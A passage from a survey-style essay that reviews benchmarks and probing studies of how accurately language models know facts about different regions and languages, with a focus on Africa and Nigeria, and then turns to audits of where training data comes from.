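Newer models still show a regional order, though not quite the same one. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) compiled 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, all taken from Wikipedia tables. The F1 score combines the share of correct items that a model lists with the share of its listed items that are correct. GPT-5.4 scored 36.5 out of 100, the best result without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.7 with it.

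In every family of models, scores were lowest for Africa and Asia and highest for the Americas and Europe. South America's high scores are surprising given its large errors on the probe's map, though models also scored better on Latin America than on Sub-Saharan Africa in the history questions of Hauser and colleagues. The choice of subjects may explain the high scores, because the question writers looked for popular subjects with a table on Wikipedia and so were unlikely to include an obscure town in Bolivia.

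The ranking is also less certain than the number of questions suggests, because North America accounts for 78 per cent of them, leaving about 2,000 for all the other continents together. Questions about travel were the easiest and questions about lifestyle the hardest, so a different mix of subjects could change a continent's rank.

The models fail mostly because they cannot recall the relevant facts. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the Wikipedia page behind each question, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6 to 84.7, and that of Ministral 3 3B, the weakest model tested, rose from 3.3 to 37.6.

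Models also fail on local facts inside the United States, which English text probably covers better than any other country. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested 13 model configurations on 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. The questions were drawn from official statistics, local news and local Reddit forums.

| Best accuracy (%) | Narrative questions | Numerical questions |
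|---|---|---|
| Without web search | 52.5 | 12.8 |
| With web search | 56.8 | 15.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best score on narrative questions, both with and without search, and on numerical questions without search. GPT-4.1 has the best score on numerical questions with search, but search lowered its accuracy on narrative questions from 47.0 to 35.6 per cent.

The numerical scores understate how accurate the models are, because an answer counts only if it is within 2 per cent of the true value. The questions cover quantities such as median household income, the share of cropland that farmers fertilise, and the number of mining businesses without employees per 1,000 residents. If a county's median household income is $60,000, the answer has to be within $1,200. A model could distinguish rich counties from poor ones fairly well and still score close to zero.

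LocalBench is therefore better evidence about the effect of detail than about the effect of region, much like the obscure schools and bridges on Gurnee and Tegmark's New York list. It also suggests that a district in Ghana is better compared with an American county than with the United States as a whole.

### Fact-checking claims from six regions

In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) asked three models to label news claims as true, false or unclear. They used 100 claims from each of six regions, half of them true and half false. The table gives the models' accuracy when given only the claim.

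| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 43 | 66 | 67 |
| Latin America | 60 | 82 | 83 |
| Middle East | 63 | 85 | 76 |
| Asia-Pacific | 73 | 87 | 84 |
| Europe | 76 | 92 | 87 |
| North America | 75 | 97 | 96 |

With 100 claims per region, differences of a few points mean little. Llama does about equally well on Latin America and Asia-Pacific, though Coelho and colleagues place one in the Global South and the other in the Global North. However, all three models clearly do worst on Africa.

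The scoring counts *unclear* as a wrong answer, so caution lowers a score as much as ignorance does. GPT-4o got 58 fewer claims right for the Global South than for the Global North. Across all 600 claims, it gave 26 wrong verdicts and answered *unclear* 184 times. Even if all 26 wrong verdicts concerned the Global South, at least 32 of the 58 must come from GPT-4o answering *unclear* more often for that region. Llama, by contrast, answered *unclear* only 7 times, so wrong verdicts account for at least 34 of the 41 claims in its gap.

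Coelho and colleagues then let the models look things up on Wikipedia. Accuracy fell in almost every region, largely because the models answered *unclear* more often. Claude dropped from 97 to 74 per cent on North American claims and from 66 to 24 per cent on African ones. Its accuracy gap between the Global North and the Global South grew from 14 to 29 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap stayed at about 19 points, but the ratio between its two accuracies rose from 1.35 to 1.8.

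This looks like the opposite of the Cohere result, where search almost closed the gap, probably because the relevant information was easier to find there. The World Bank publishes a population figure for Chad just as it does for France, while a claim from Chadian news may have no counterpart on Wikipedia. When Coelho and colleagues supplied the right article, accuracy was between 97 and 100 per cent for every region and model. The African claims were therefore no harder to judge with the right evidence, although they may still have been harder to guess without it.

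*Large Language Models Are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) used ratings, a looser kind of question. According to Coelho and colleagues' summary, models were biased against places with poorer living conditions, such as those in Africa, on both objective and subjective topics. A low rating on an objective topic may be correct, so only the part that goes beyond the real difference is an error. Subjective topics have no true value to compare with, and a low rating there shows prejudice more than a gap in knowledge.

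This tendency could still affect factual answers. A model that hasn't learned a country's figure may answer from its associations with the region. Such answers would be least accurate for countries unlike their neighbours, such as Mauritius, where nearly everyone has electricity.

### A test on which Africa comes first

In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) looked for the same regional disadvantage and did not find it. Their test, GeoTemp, gives a model the date and time in one city. The model must then give the time in another city or, in a harder version, the time there some hours later. The test covers every pairing of 289 cities in 217 countries and territories.

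The best of the eight open models, Llama3-70B, answered 56.1 per cent of the simpler questions correctly. It did best on African countries, well on South America and the area around Russia, and significantly worse on North America, Oceania, Greenland and Antarctica. The results showed no clear pattern in favour of Western or richer places when grouped by continent, population or income.

The task itself probably explains much of this. Most of the United States and Canada observe summer time, as do New Zealand and south-eastern Australia, but Russia, most of South America and all but a few African countries do not. Greenland changed its standard time in 2023, the year in which all the questions are set. Holtermann and colleagues sampled 200 of Llama3-70B's mistakes on the harder version and traced 25.3 per cent to the handling of summer time.

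African time zones are also easy to guess. The mainland uses only four, all whole hours apart. An hour corresponds to 15 degrees of longitude, or about 1,670 km at the equator, so a model that misplaced Kampala by 500 km could still give its time zone correctly.

The choice of cities favours Africa too. Holtermann and colleagues took them from a database of time zones, which lists only one or two places for most countries. In much of Africa, that means the capital or the largest city, but countries with many zones also have small places listed. The comparison is therefore partly between well-known cities such as Nairobi and far less known places such as Atikokan in Canada.

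The results by name support this reading. Holtermann and colleagues measured each model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts a text, on the sentence "I live in" followed by the city and country. Llama3-70B's accuracy was 53.9 per cent when both cities had fairly low perplexity and 29.9 per cent when both were in the quarter with the highest. Perplexity is only a rough proxy for how often a name appears in the training text, because it also depends on the country's name and how the model splits up the city's. Still, accuracy here was lower for rare names, even though it was not lower for poor regions.

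GeoTemp also shows how often a model can fail to use facts that it gives correctly when asked directly. When Holtermann and colleagues asked for each city's time zone, Llama3-70B was right for 90 per cent of them. If its mistakes were independent, it would get both zones right in about 81 per cent of pairs, well above the 56.1 per cent accuracy it achieved. Summer time probably accounts for some of the difference. Adding the time zones to the prompt raised its accuracy on the harder version to 76.3 per cent, from 33.4 per cent according to the paper's results section or 25.4 per cent according to its introduction.

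A model can give the locations and local times of African capitals correctly while answering questions about African unemployment or news much less accurately. GeoTemp is good evidence that no single ranking of regions holds for every kind of question. It casts little doubt on the gaps in WorldBench, because its questions require little knowledge of a place beyond its rough longitude.

### Too few questions to see a gap

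Many general benchmarks could not detect even a large regional gap. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Only 362, or 8.4 per cent, concern the Global South. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, including 117 that ask when a municipality was founded. Zahra and colleagues traced this cluster to a single contributor. Without Colombia, 234 questions on the Global South remain, or 5.41 per cent of the benchmark.

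They also scored the questions for cultural bias, but their raters agreed poorly on three of the six criteria, so the counts are more reliable than the bias scores.

If a model's accuracy on the 362 questions fell by 20 percentage points, its overall score would drop by only 1.7 points. A separate score for the Global South would not help much either, because with 234 questions and an accuracy near 50 per cent, its margin of error is about 6 points in each direction. The margin for any one country would be far wider. A score for Colombia would mostly measure whether a model knows the founding dates of small towns, and few models would know those dates for small towns in France.

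SimpleQA's selection of questions could also hide a gap between countries. It kept questions partly because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had trouble answering them. If models know more about France than about Niger, this filter removes more of the ordinary questions about France and leaves the obscure ones. The remaining questions about the two countries could then look equally hard, even though a model would do much better on typical questions about France.

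## Separating the language of the question from the place it concerns

A model that gives a wrong fertility rate for Nigeria when asked in Yorùbá may never have learned the figure, in which case it would also fail in English. Or it may know the figure but handle Yorùbá badly. A single wrong answer is not enough to distinguish the first cause, a knowledge effect, from the second, a language effect. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) tested 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that language effects do occur, since a model can recall a fact in one language and miss it in another.

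Separating the effect of the language from the effect of the place requires asking about each place in each language. Asking about Nigeria and Britain in the same language shows how much accuracy is lost because of the country, and asking about Britain in both English and Yorùbá shows how much is lost because of the language when the facts are well known.

### A hundred questions, five languages, three countries

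*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) fills in such a grid. Native speakers and statisticians at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about population and health in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, and translated them into English. Each question has versions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, with answers from official statistics. The study tested eight models on the resulting 1,500 items. Six are large general models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and two are 8-billion-parameter models adapted to African languages.

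| Average accuracy (%) | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| United States | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

In English, the models score about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the other two countries. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowers scores by 9 points on Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points on the others. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that what the models know about a country affects scores more than the language of the question does. This is clearly right for wrong answers about Nigeria, since the average model misses 80 of the 100 questions in English and only 9 more in Yorùbá.

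### Why Yorùbá costs fewer points on Nigerian facts

A change of language can only take away answers that a model would otherwise have got right. Suppose a model knows a share K of the facts in English and can still produce a share r of those in another language. Its accuracy falls from K to Kr, so the drop is

K(1 − r)

If r is 0.55, the score drops by about 22 points when K is 50 per cent and by 9 points when K is 20 per cent, which almost exactly matches the Yorùbá results. Dividing each score by the English score for the same country gives r directly.

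| Share of English accuracy kept (%) | Nigeria | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pidgin | 87 | 91 | 88 |
| Hausa | 75 | 72 | 70 |
| Igbo | 66 | 70 | 67 |
| Yorùbá | 56 | 56 | 53 |

Changing the language of a question changes the number of correct answers by about the same proportion whichever country the question concerns, so the relative gap between countries stays about the same. Nigeria's score is 30 points below Britain's in English and 16 points below in Yorùbá, but it is between 39 and 43 per cent of Britain's in every language.

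The comparison of 30 points with 9 therefore overstates the knowledge effect. It uses the drop from changing the country in English, where that drop is largest, and the drop from changing the language on Nigerian facts, where that drop is smallest. For a British or American question in English, changing the country lowers the score by 30 points, and changing the language to Yorùbá lowers it by 23. Averaged over both orders of change, the country accounts for 23 points and Yorùbá for 16. The country still matters more, but by a factor of about 1.4 instead of more than 3. Its lead is larger for Pidgin, Hausa and Igbo.

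The averages also combine models that differ in how much the language of the question affects them. On British and American facts, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 do nearly as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lose about two thirds of their accuracy. For the strongest models, nearly all of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from the country the question concerns. The best three score 66 to 79 per cent on British and American facts in English, and 28 or 29 per cent on Nigerian facts.

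Part of the 30-point gap may arise because some answers are easier to guess. Eight of the British questions and nine of the American ones concern water and sanitation, where a guess close to 100 per cent is usually right for a rich country. Even if models got all of these questions right by guessing, that would explain less than a third of the gap, though other health questions could also be easy to guess.

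Afolabi and colleagues also argue that online prominence cannot explain the gap, because models do no better on the United States than on the less prominent United Kingdom. This is weak evidence, since both countries may be covered so well that further mentions add nothing, which is not true of Nigeria.

### Answering in English, and models adapted to Nigeria

If models knew Nigerian facts but could not express them in Yorùbá, answering in English should help. Afolabi and colleagues kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 points for Pidgin and 1.9 for Yorùbá, and fell by 0.9 for Hausa and 0.2 for Igbo. They conclude that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know it.

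Although most of the answers are numbers, which hardly need translating, the model still has to read the question in Yorùbá. One question asks for the age range of the women interviewed in the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. All eight models gave the right answer, 15 to 49, in English. Seven did so in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá. Four models could therefore give the right answer in English but not in Yorùbá, probably because they misread the question.

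The two adapted models were built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. Here is how they compare with three of the larger ones on Nigeria.

| Accuracy on Nigeria (%) | Parameters | English | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-ATLaS | 8 billion | 15 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 8 billion | 11 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 18 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 17 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
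| Claude Opus 5 | undisclosed | 28 | 21 | 25 | 24 |

Afolabi and colleagues judge that adaptation neither taught the models Nigerian facts nor kept their accuracy from falling when the language changed, since both adapted models lose about half their accuracy when questions are in Yorùbá instead of English, as the six larger models do on average. AfroLlama-V1 scored zero in Igbo because it had no Igbo training. N-ATLaS was trained on about 200,000 examples each in Igbo and Hausa, but did only half as well in Igbo as in Hausa.

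The results also allow a more favourable reading of N-ATLaS. Its average across the four Nigerian languages is 9.2 per cent, the same as Qwen3's and above the 6.2 per cent of Mistral Large 3, which has over 80 times as many parameters. Differences of three or four questions in a hundred mean little, but they don't suggest that adaptation was useless. The obvious test of adaptation would be a comparison with the original Llama-3, which is not among the eight models.

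### How much rests on one survey

The answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions come from the final report of the 2024 Demographic and Health Survey. A model that learned little of that report would get most of the test wrong, however much else it knew about Nigeria. Across all five languages, the models averaged 8.6 per cent on these 81 questions and 59.8 per cent on eleven questions about the statistical system, such as what an abbreviation stands for.

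Afolabi and colleagues reply that the survey's recent date is not the cause, because questions from the 2006 census score just as badly, at 9.2 per cent. But only three questions come from that census. The British and American answers also mostly date from 2020 or later, but they come from a wider range of releases. The 20 per cent is therefore better evidence about survey figures than about Nigerian facts in general.

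Claude Opus 5 marked all the answers, including its own, and no human checked a sample of the marks. This probably matters little for the short numerical answers, which can be compared with a reference value. It could matter more for the three questions that ask for an explanation.

### All 54 African countries

To find out whether Nigeria is unusual, Afolabi and colleagues built a set of 118 to 125 English questions for each African country and gave the sets to Claude Opus 5.

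| Subject | Questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 689 | 95.8 |
| Politics | 642 | 97.7 |
| Official statistics | 5,358 | 26.0 |

Nigeria's overall score of 36.0 per cent is below the average of 40.1. Chad has the lowest score, 28.8 per cent, and Morocco the highest, 58.4. These scores include roughly 25 questions per country on culture and politics, which the model nearly always answers correctly. On the statistics alone, it would score about 10 per cent for Chad and about 50 per cent for Morocco, so the differences within Africa are larger than in the published scores.

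The difference between subjects partly reflects how well known the facts are. The questions on culture and politics cover facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, which writers everywhere repeat. Models also struggle with numbers about places outside Africa, as LocalBench found for American counties. The extension shows how widely the weakness with statistics extends. It does not measure the effect of language or of place, because it covers one model and one language and has no British or American set built from the same sources.

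### Everyday culture

In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite, that language is the larger problem. Native speakers in 12 African countries wrote roughly 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about photographs of local life. The questions are in English and 15 African languages, including Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa, with four possible answers each. As a control, Tonja and colleagues used AfriXNLI, an existing test of whether one sentence follows from another, which requires language skills but little knowledge.

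| Accuracy (%) | Culture, English | Culture, African languages | Control, English | Control, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7 | 76.3 | 89.7 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2 | 41.5 | 78.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 49.8 | 31.3 | 81.1 | 34.3 |

In languages other than English, accuracy fell by 13 to 47 points on the control and by 2 to 20 points on culture. Tonja and colleagues infer from the larger drop that poor language understanding is the main limitation. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the kind of fact being tested. People write a great deal about everyday culture, so models answer many questions about it correctly in English, and their accuracy can fall in Yorùbá. Official statistics are largely missing, so accuracy on them is already low in English and can't fall much further.

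This explanation fits the formula above, and the gap between 96 and 26 per cent in the 54-country test supports it. But the two studies also measure the problem differently. Tonja and colleagues compare two drops that both come from a change of language, so neither measures missing knowledge. Errors in English are a better guide to that. Gemini misses 21 per cent of the culture questions in English and only 2 per cent more in African languages. For Qwen the figures are 50 and 18. Measured as in *NaijaFacts*, language is therefore the smaller problem here too, although the English errors include failures to interpret the photograph.

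Models also know less about everyday culture than the 96 per cent score suggests. Without four answers to choose from, Gemini answered only 38 per cent of the questions correctly in English. Tonja and colleagues had asked for difficult questions, whereas the 54-country set covers well-known facts.

The multiple-choice format also hides part of the language effect, because guessing alone yields 25 per cent. After correcting for guessing, Qwen scores about 33 per cent in English and 8 per cent in African languages, which is only a quarter of its English score. Gemini's corrected score in African languages is about 95 per cent of its English score. *NaijaFacts* shows a similar contrast between strong and weak models on British and American facts.

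Tonja and colleagues qualify their conclusion. If weak language skills explained the culture scores, a model should do worst on culture in the languages where it does worst on the controls. The correlations between culture and control scores were generally weak and not statistically significant.

### News events and local facts

For recent events, the country again usually matters more than the language. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) covers events from 2015 to April 2025 in 22 countries, plus a set of worldwide importance. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote questions in English from the news reports behind each event. For the 16 countries that do not mainly use English, it also translated the questions into the country's main language. Almeida and colleagues put the resulting 23,446 questions to nine models.

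In 12 of the 16 countries, accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had one of the lowest scores. Switching to the local language changed the average score by less than 3 points in 10 countries. The large drops were in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea).

Those two drops may partly reflect poor translations by DeepSeek-V3. If its Tok Pisin is weak, other models will fail on questions that no speaker would have written. Papua New Guinea also has only 59 questions in each language. Qwen2-72B lost the most accuracy outside English, largely because it declined to answer more often. *TiEBe* has no Amharic questions about American events, so it cannot show whether switching to Amharic would lower accuracy even more on better-known facts, as the results for Yorùbá suggest.

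Asking in the local language can also help. For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers wrote questions from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages, keeping only topics of local interest. Eight of the 11 models did better on these questions in the original language than in English translation. The advantage was about 6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The larger gap may partly reflect formatting, because answers had to match the reference word for word and chat models strayed from the required format most often in English.

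The two findings are compatible because what matters is the language in which people write about a fact. A page about a singer known only in Sweden is probably in Swedish. Nigeria publishes its official statistics in English, so a question in Yorùbá about a Nigerian birth rate concerns a local fact, but its source is in another language. That may be why the combination of Yorùbá and Nigeria scored lowest in the *NaijaFacts* grid, even though the two often appear together in text.

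### Country networks in different languages

A model's answers cannot show whether the language of the question changes the map inside the model. Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, looked for links between countries in GPT-2 and in two multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM. For each country, they took 100 news sentences that mention it and 300 that do not, and found the units that best distinguish the two groups. They treated countries that shared many of these units as similar, joined all the countries into a network along the strongest similarities, and counted how many links matched real borders.

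Networks produced with English sentences from American news linked about half the countries to their real neighbours within two steps. Faisal and Anastasopoulos then machine-translated the same sentences, which kept the content fixed. English and French gave the best networks, while the scores for Russian, Greek and Korean were less than half as high. BLOOM's training text did not include these three languages, so its low scores are unsurprising, but mGPT also did badly.

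The choice of sentences can matter as much as the language. English news from other countries gave worse networks than American news, and Chinese sentences from Chinese news did worse than translated American ones. BLOOM's network was almost as good when the examples were incoherent text, as long as the two groups of examples still differed. Some of the gap between languages could come from how sharply the translated examples contrast rather than from a poorer map.

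The hidden states of a whole language can also be crowded together, much as those of rare country names are in BERT. Meyer and Buys, in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, compared 30 languages in nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They measured the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen tokens in each language. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this similarity had a correlation of −0.95 with the amount of available text, so hidden states tended to be more alike in languages with less text. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, from a family with stronger multilingual abilities, the correlation was only −0.25.

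Amharic did not fit the trend. It is the only one of the 30 languages not written in the Latin alphabet, and it shares no tokens with the others, so its script may add to the problems that scarce text causes. The same could be true of the Amharic questions in *TiEBe*.

Crowding of hidden states does not seem to be the main reason for poor answers. Meyer and Buys trained the models further on ten African languages, with and without a penalty that pushes hidden states apart. In Qwen3-8B, the penalty lowered the average similarity between hidden states by 0.69, but average accuracy on three tests in those languages was 25.3 per cent with it and 25.2 per cent without. None of the tests involves locating a place, so crowding could still affect a map more than it affects these scores.

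### More languages or thinner coverage

Text in other languages could improve a map by supplying mentions of places and regional words that English text lacks. It could also make the map worse, because a model of fixed size has to divide its parameters among more languages.

The extra text clearly carries locations. Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012), in *The Chinese Route Argument*, applied the newspaper method of Louwerse and Zwaan to 86 megabytes of Chinese books and 72 megabytes of Arabic books and news. The recovered positions correlated with the true ones at 0.57 for 48 large Chinese cities and at 0.53 for 50 cities in the Middle East, compared with 0.13 for random positions. The Arabic map mostly sorts cities into groups of countries. Iranian cities lie together, and so do most Iraqi ones, but Syrian and Saudi cities share a third cluster, in which Aleppo and Jeddah, about 1,600 km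 apart, are almost at the same point.

Godey and colleagues found that multilingual neural models did not produce better world maps than English ones. XLM-R had a lower R² than comparable English models, even though they had expected its training text to be more geographically diverse. mGPT did slightly worse than Pythia models of the same size.

The test favours English models in several ways, so this result is weaker evidence of divided capacity than it appears. The question around each name was in English, and the places came from English Wikipedia. Comparing models by size is also misleading, because XLM-R has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, and in its smaller version the table that stores them takes up roughly two thirds of the parameters, leaving fewer for everything else. Godey and colleagues also don't report these models' errors by continent. A multilingual model could place towns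 in Peru or Indonesia better than an English one and still have a lower overall R² because it places British towns worse.

Meyer and Buys's results from further training give some support to the idea that capacity matters. Average accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.5 points in models with up to 3 billion parameters, but rose by 3.3 points in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Meyer and Buys tested only the African languages, so we can't tell whether the further training also made the models lose English knowledge.

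### The same place under another name

The most direct test would name the same places in different languages and scripts and compare the results. The large studies of coordinates do not do this. *GPSBench*, for instance, uses only English prompts.

The closest experiment uses names of people rather than places. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belong to the same person. The researchers wrote 601 pairs of names in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1 per cent of the matching pairs in Latin letters and only 8.5 per cent in Devanagari, while almost never accepting a false match.

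A probe of the hidden states, trained only on the Latin names, classified 92.5 per cent of the Devanagari pairs correctly, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, while the model itself managed 52.5 per cent. Adding a constant to the model's score for *yes* raised its accuracy to 87.9 per cent, so the model mostly had the information but answered *no* too often.

Similar spelling helps explain the probe's success, since a simple comparison of letters did equally well on the original pairs. When Gopal and colleagues made the names in the false matches more alike, the probe scored 90.8 per cent and the letter comparison 79.6 per cent. Using the usual Latin spelling of the Devanagari names reliably improved results, but automatically converting them into Latin letters did not. A model might therefore handle a well-known place like a rare one when its name appears in an unfamiliar form.

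*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) shows, in a simplified model, that two languages can produce the same pattern of distances but in different directions. A probe trained on one language then fails on the other unless the training text mixes the two. The Yorùbá names of Nigerian cities could therefore form a good map that a probe trained on English names would fail to recover.

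The patterns seem to match across languages with plenty of text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used models that had each learned a single language, and transferred concepts from the English model to the French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models by rotating the hidden states. This succeeded 66 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 98 per cent for transfers within one model. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) reports a similar transfer between English and Chinese for the historical period of a text. Neither result is strong evidence about Yorùbá, which has far less text.

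A test on Nigerian cities would need two probes, one trained on English names and one trained only on Yorùbá names. Both would be tested on Yorùbá names, such as *Èkó* for Lagos. If only the second probe worked, the model would have a Yorùbá map in different coordinates, and if both failed, it would probably have no usable map under Yorùbá names. Cities spelled the same in both languages, such as Kano, would need a separate score, because the English probe could place them even if the model had learned nothing from Yorùbá text.

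## How errors line up with what the training text contains

If a model cannot place Lagos under its Yorùbá name, the most likely reason is that the name rarely appears in its training text. Checking this means measuring how much of the text covers a place, which can be defined in several ways. A page can be in the language of one country, be published in another and describe a third. It can also name a country many times without stating the fact being tested. Audits of the same text therefore produce very different results depending on what they count.

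### Languages and countries of origin

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) reports that English made up about 93 per cent of GPT-3's training text and 90 per cent of Llama-2's. Newer public collections include more text in other languages. FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages up to 2025, has over 15 trillion tokens of English, and its companion FineWeb-2 has over 3 trillion words in other languages. Portuguese is the fifth most spoken language in the world, but *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) reports that it accounts for only about 2 per cent of pages in a typical web crawl. Wikipedia is also uneven. Afolabi and colleagues count about 1,600 articles in Nigerian Pidgin, and the Nigerian languages they tested have between a tenth and a thousandth as many articles as better-covered languages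 with similar numbers of speakers.

English training text leans towards the United States. Nayeem and Rafiei compared six training collections, including Wikipedia, with American and British books, and found that between 72 and 80 per cent of the text was closer to American usage. British conventions are also standard in India, Nigeria and Australia, so these countries and Britain probably share most of the rest. However, the method classes every text as either American or British, and a Nigerian page could be classed as either.

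A more direct approach is to infer a page's country from its web address. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried this on all 30.9 billion pages of FineWeb and FineWeb-2 and could assign a country to only 26 per cent. The largest group was English pages from Britain, at 1.33 billion, which seems inconsistent with the dominance of American usage. This is probably because British sites often have addresses ending in .uk, while most American sites use .com, which does not indicate a country.

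Different ways of locating a web page often give different countries. In a sample of the most reliable labels, the labelled country matched the server's location for 22 per cent of pages and the country declared in the page's code for 41 per cent. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since a newspaper in Cairo can rent a server in France, but any percentage for "text from Africa" depends heavily on how pages are located.

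Al Ghussin and colleagues report that some world regions have more than 100 times as much text as others, and they found only 546 pages in Chichewa from Malawi. In about a third of the country and language pairs they examined, one website supplied more than half of the pages, so those pages are far from independent evidence.

Samples can exaggerate the gaps. An earlier version of the audit used only a small part of the English text, and the Caribbean appeared to have almost none. The full collection had about 50 times more English text from the regions that had looked empty.

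### Publishers and subjects

Pages published by one country's outlets often describe another country. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for articles by state-owned, state-funded and public news outlets. Qatar's outlets supplied 3.6 million English pages, and China's supplied 2.4 million. Many of the Qatari pages presumably come from Al Jazeera, which reports mostly on other countries. The outlets in the search also supplied 7 per cent of all Hausa pages, nearly all of them from editorially independent outlets. The BBC and other foreign broadcasters have Hausa services, so some of the Hausa text a model learns from may be world news written for Nigerians rather than news about Nigeria.

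*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced 3,717 text datasets to the organisations that released them. African and South American organisations accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the tokens, and North American and European ones for 93 per cent. The lower figure is widely repeated as South America's share of training data, but it describes where the releasing organisations are based.

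These percentages describe who packages data, not who wrote it. If a Californian company released a dataset of Brazilian news, the dataset would count as North American. Developers also use these text datasets to tune a model after its main training, but a model learns most of what it learns about places during the main training. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini nevertheless cite the figure as the share of data that originates in South America. That is implausible for web text, because by their own count Portuguese alone accounts for about 2 per cent of pages, and most Portuguese speakers are Brazilian.

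*AtlasNLP* (2026) lists language datasets by the countries they represent, and 39 of 197 countries have none. But fewer than a fifth of the records name any country, so those 39 may be represented in datasets whose content has no documented origin.

Image captions give a rough idea of which places text mentions, because people often name the place in a picture. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reports that the United States accounts for 14 to 21 per cent of captions with an identifiable country in four large collections. In a fifth, Iceland comes first with 10 per cent, perhaps because of a few sites with repetitive captions. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports that English captions over-represent the United States, Britain and Canada, while Japanese captions mostly concern Japan. Text in more languages should therefore add mentions of places that people writing in English neglect.

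### Countries that models seldom name

The probabilities that language models give to country names are closely linked to the training text. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) gave ten models 955 variants of the unfinished sentence "I live in" and recorded the probability that each of 127 countries would come next. They compared these probabilities with each country's share of the world's English speakers. GPT-2 gave Canada nine times the probability of Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

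Their measure of erasure adds up the shortfalls of the countries that a model underestimates by more than a factor of three:

ER = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is a country's share of English speakers and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. A country with 10 per cent of the speakers and a probability of 2 per cent would add 0.10 × log 5, or 0.16. Across the ten models, 22 countries fell short by this much at least once. Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini did so in every model.

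Schwöbel and colleagues counted how often each country's name appears in the Pile, the training text of GPT-NeoX. Erasure was 0.46 for both GPT-NeoX and the Pile when measured against each country's number of English speakers. The model's erasure was only 0.08 when measured against the Pile's counts, so GPT-NeoX names countries in nearly the same proportions as its training text does.

A model can become more likely to name a country without learning any facts about it. Schwöbel and colleagues removed most of the erasure from GPT-2 by adjusting a small set of its parameters on the same kind of sentence. This made Pakistan a more likely answer but gave the model no new information about where Lahore is. The distinction between naming and knowing also fits the weaker result of Godey and colleagues, who found only a mild correlation between country mentions in the Pile and errors on the map.

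Mentions per person could still matter for towns. Pakistan has about six times Canada's population, so GPT-2's probability per inhabitant is roughly 50 times higher for Canada. If writers mention towns in the same proportions, a Canadian town of 100,000 people would appear about 50 times as often as a Pakistani town of that size. If those mentions are independent, the noise in the Pakistani town's position would be about seven times as large.

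### Counting a single town

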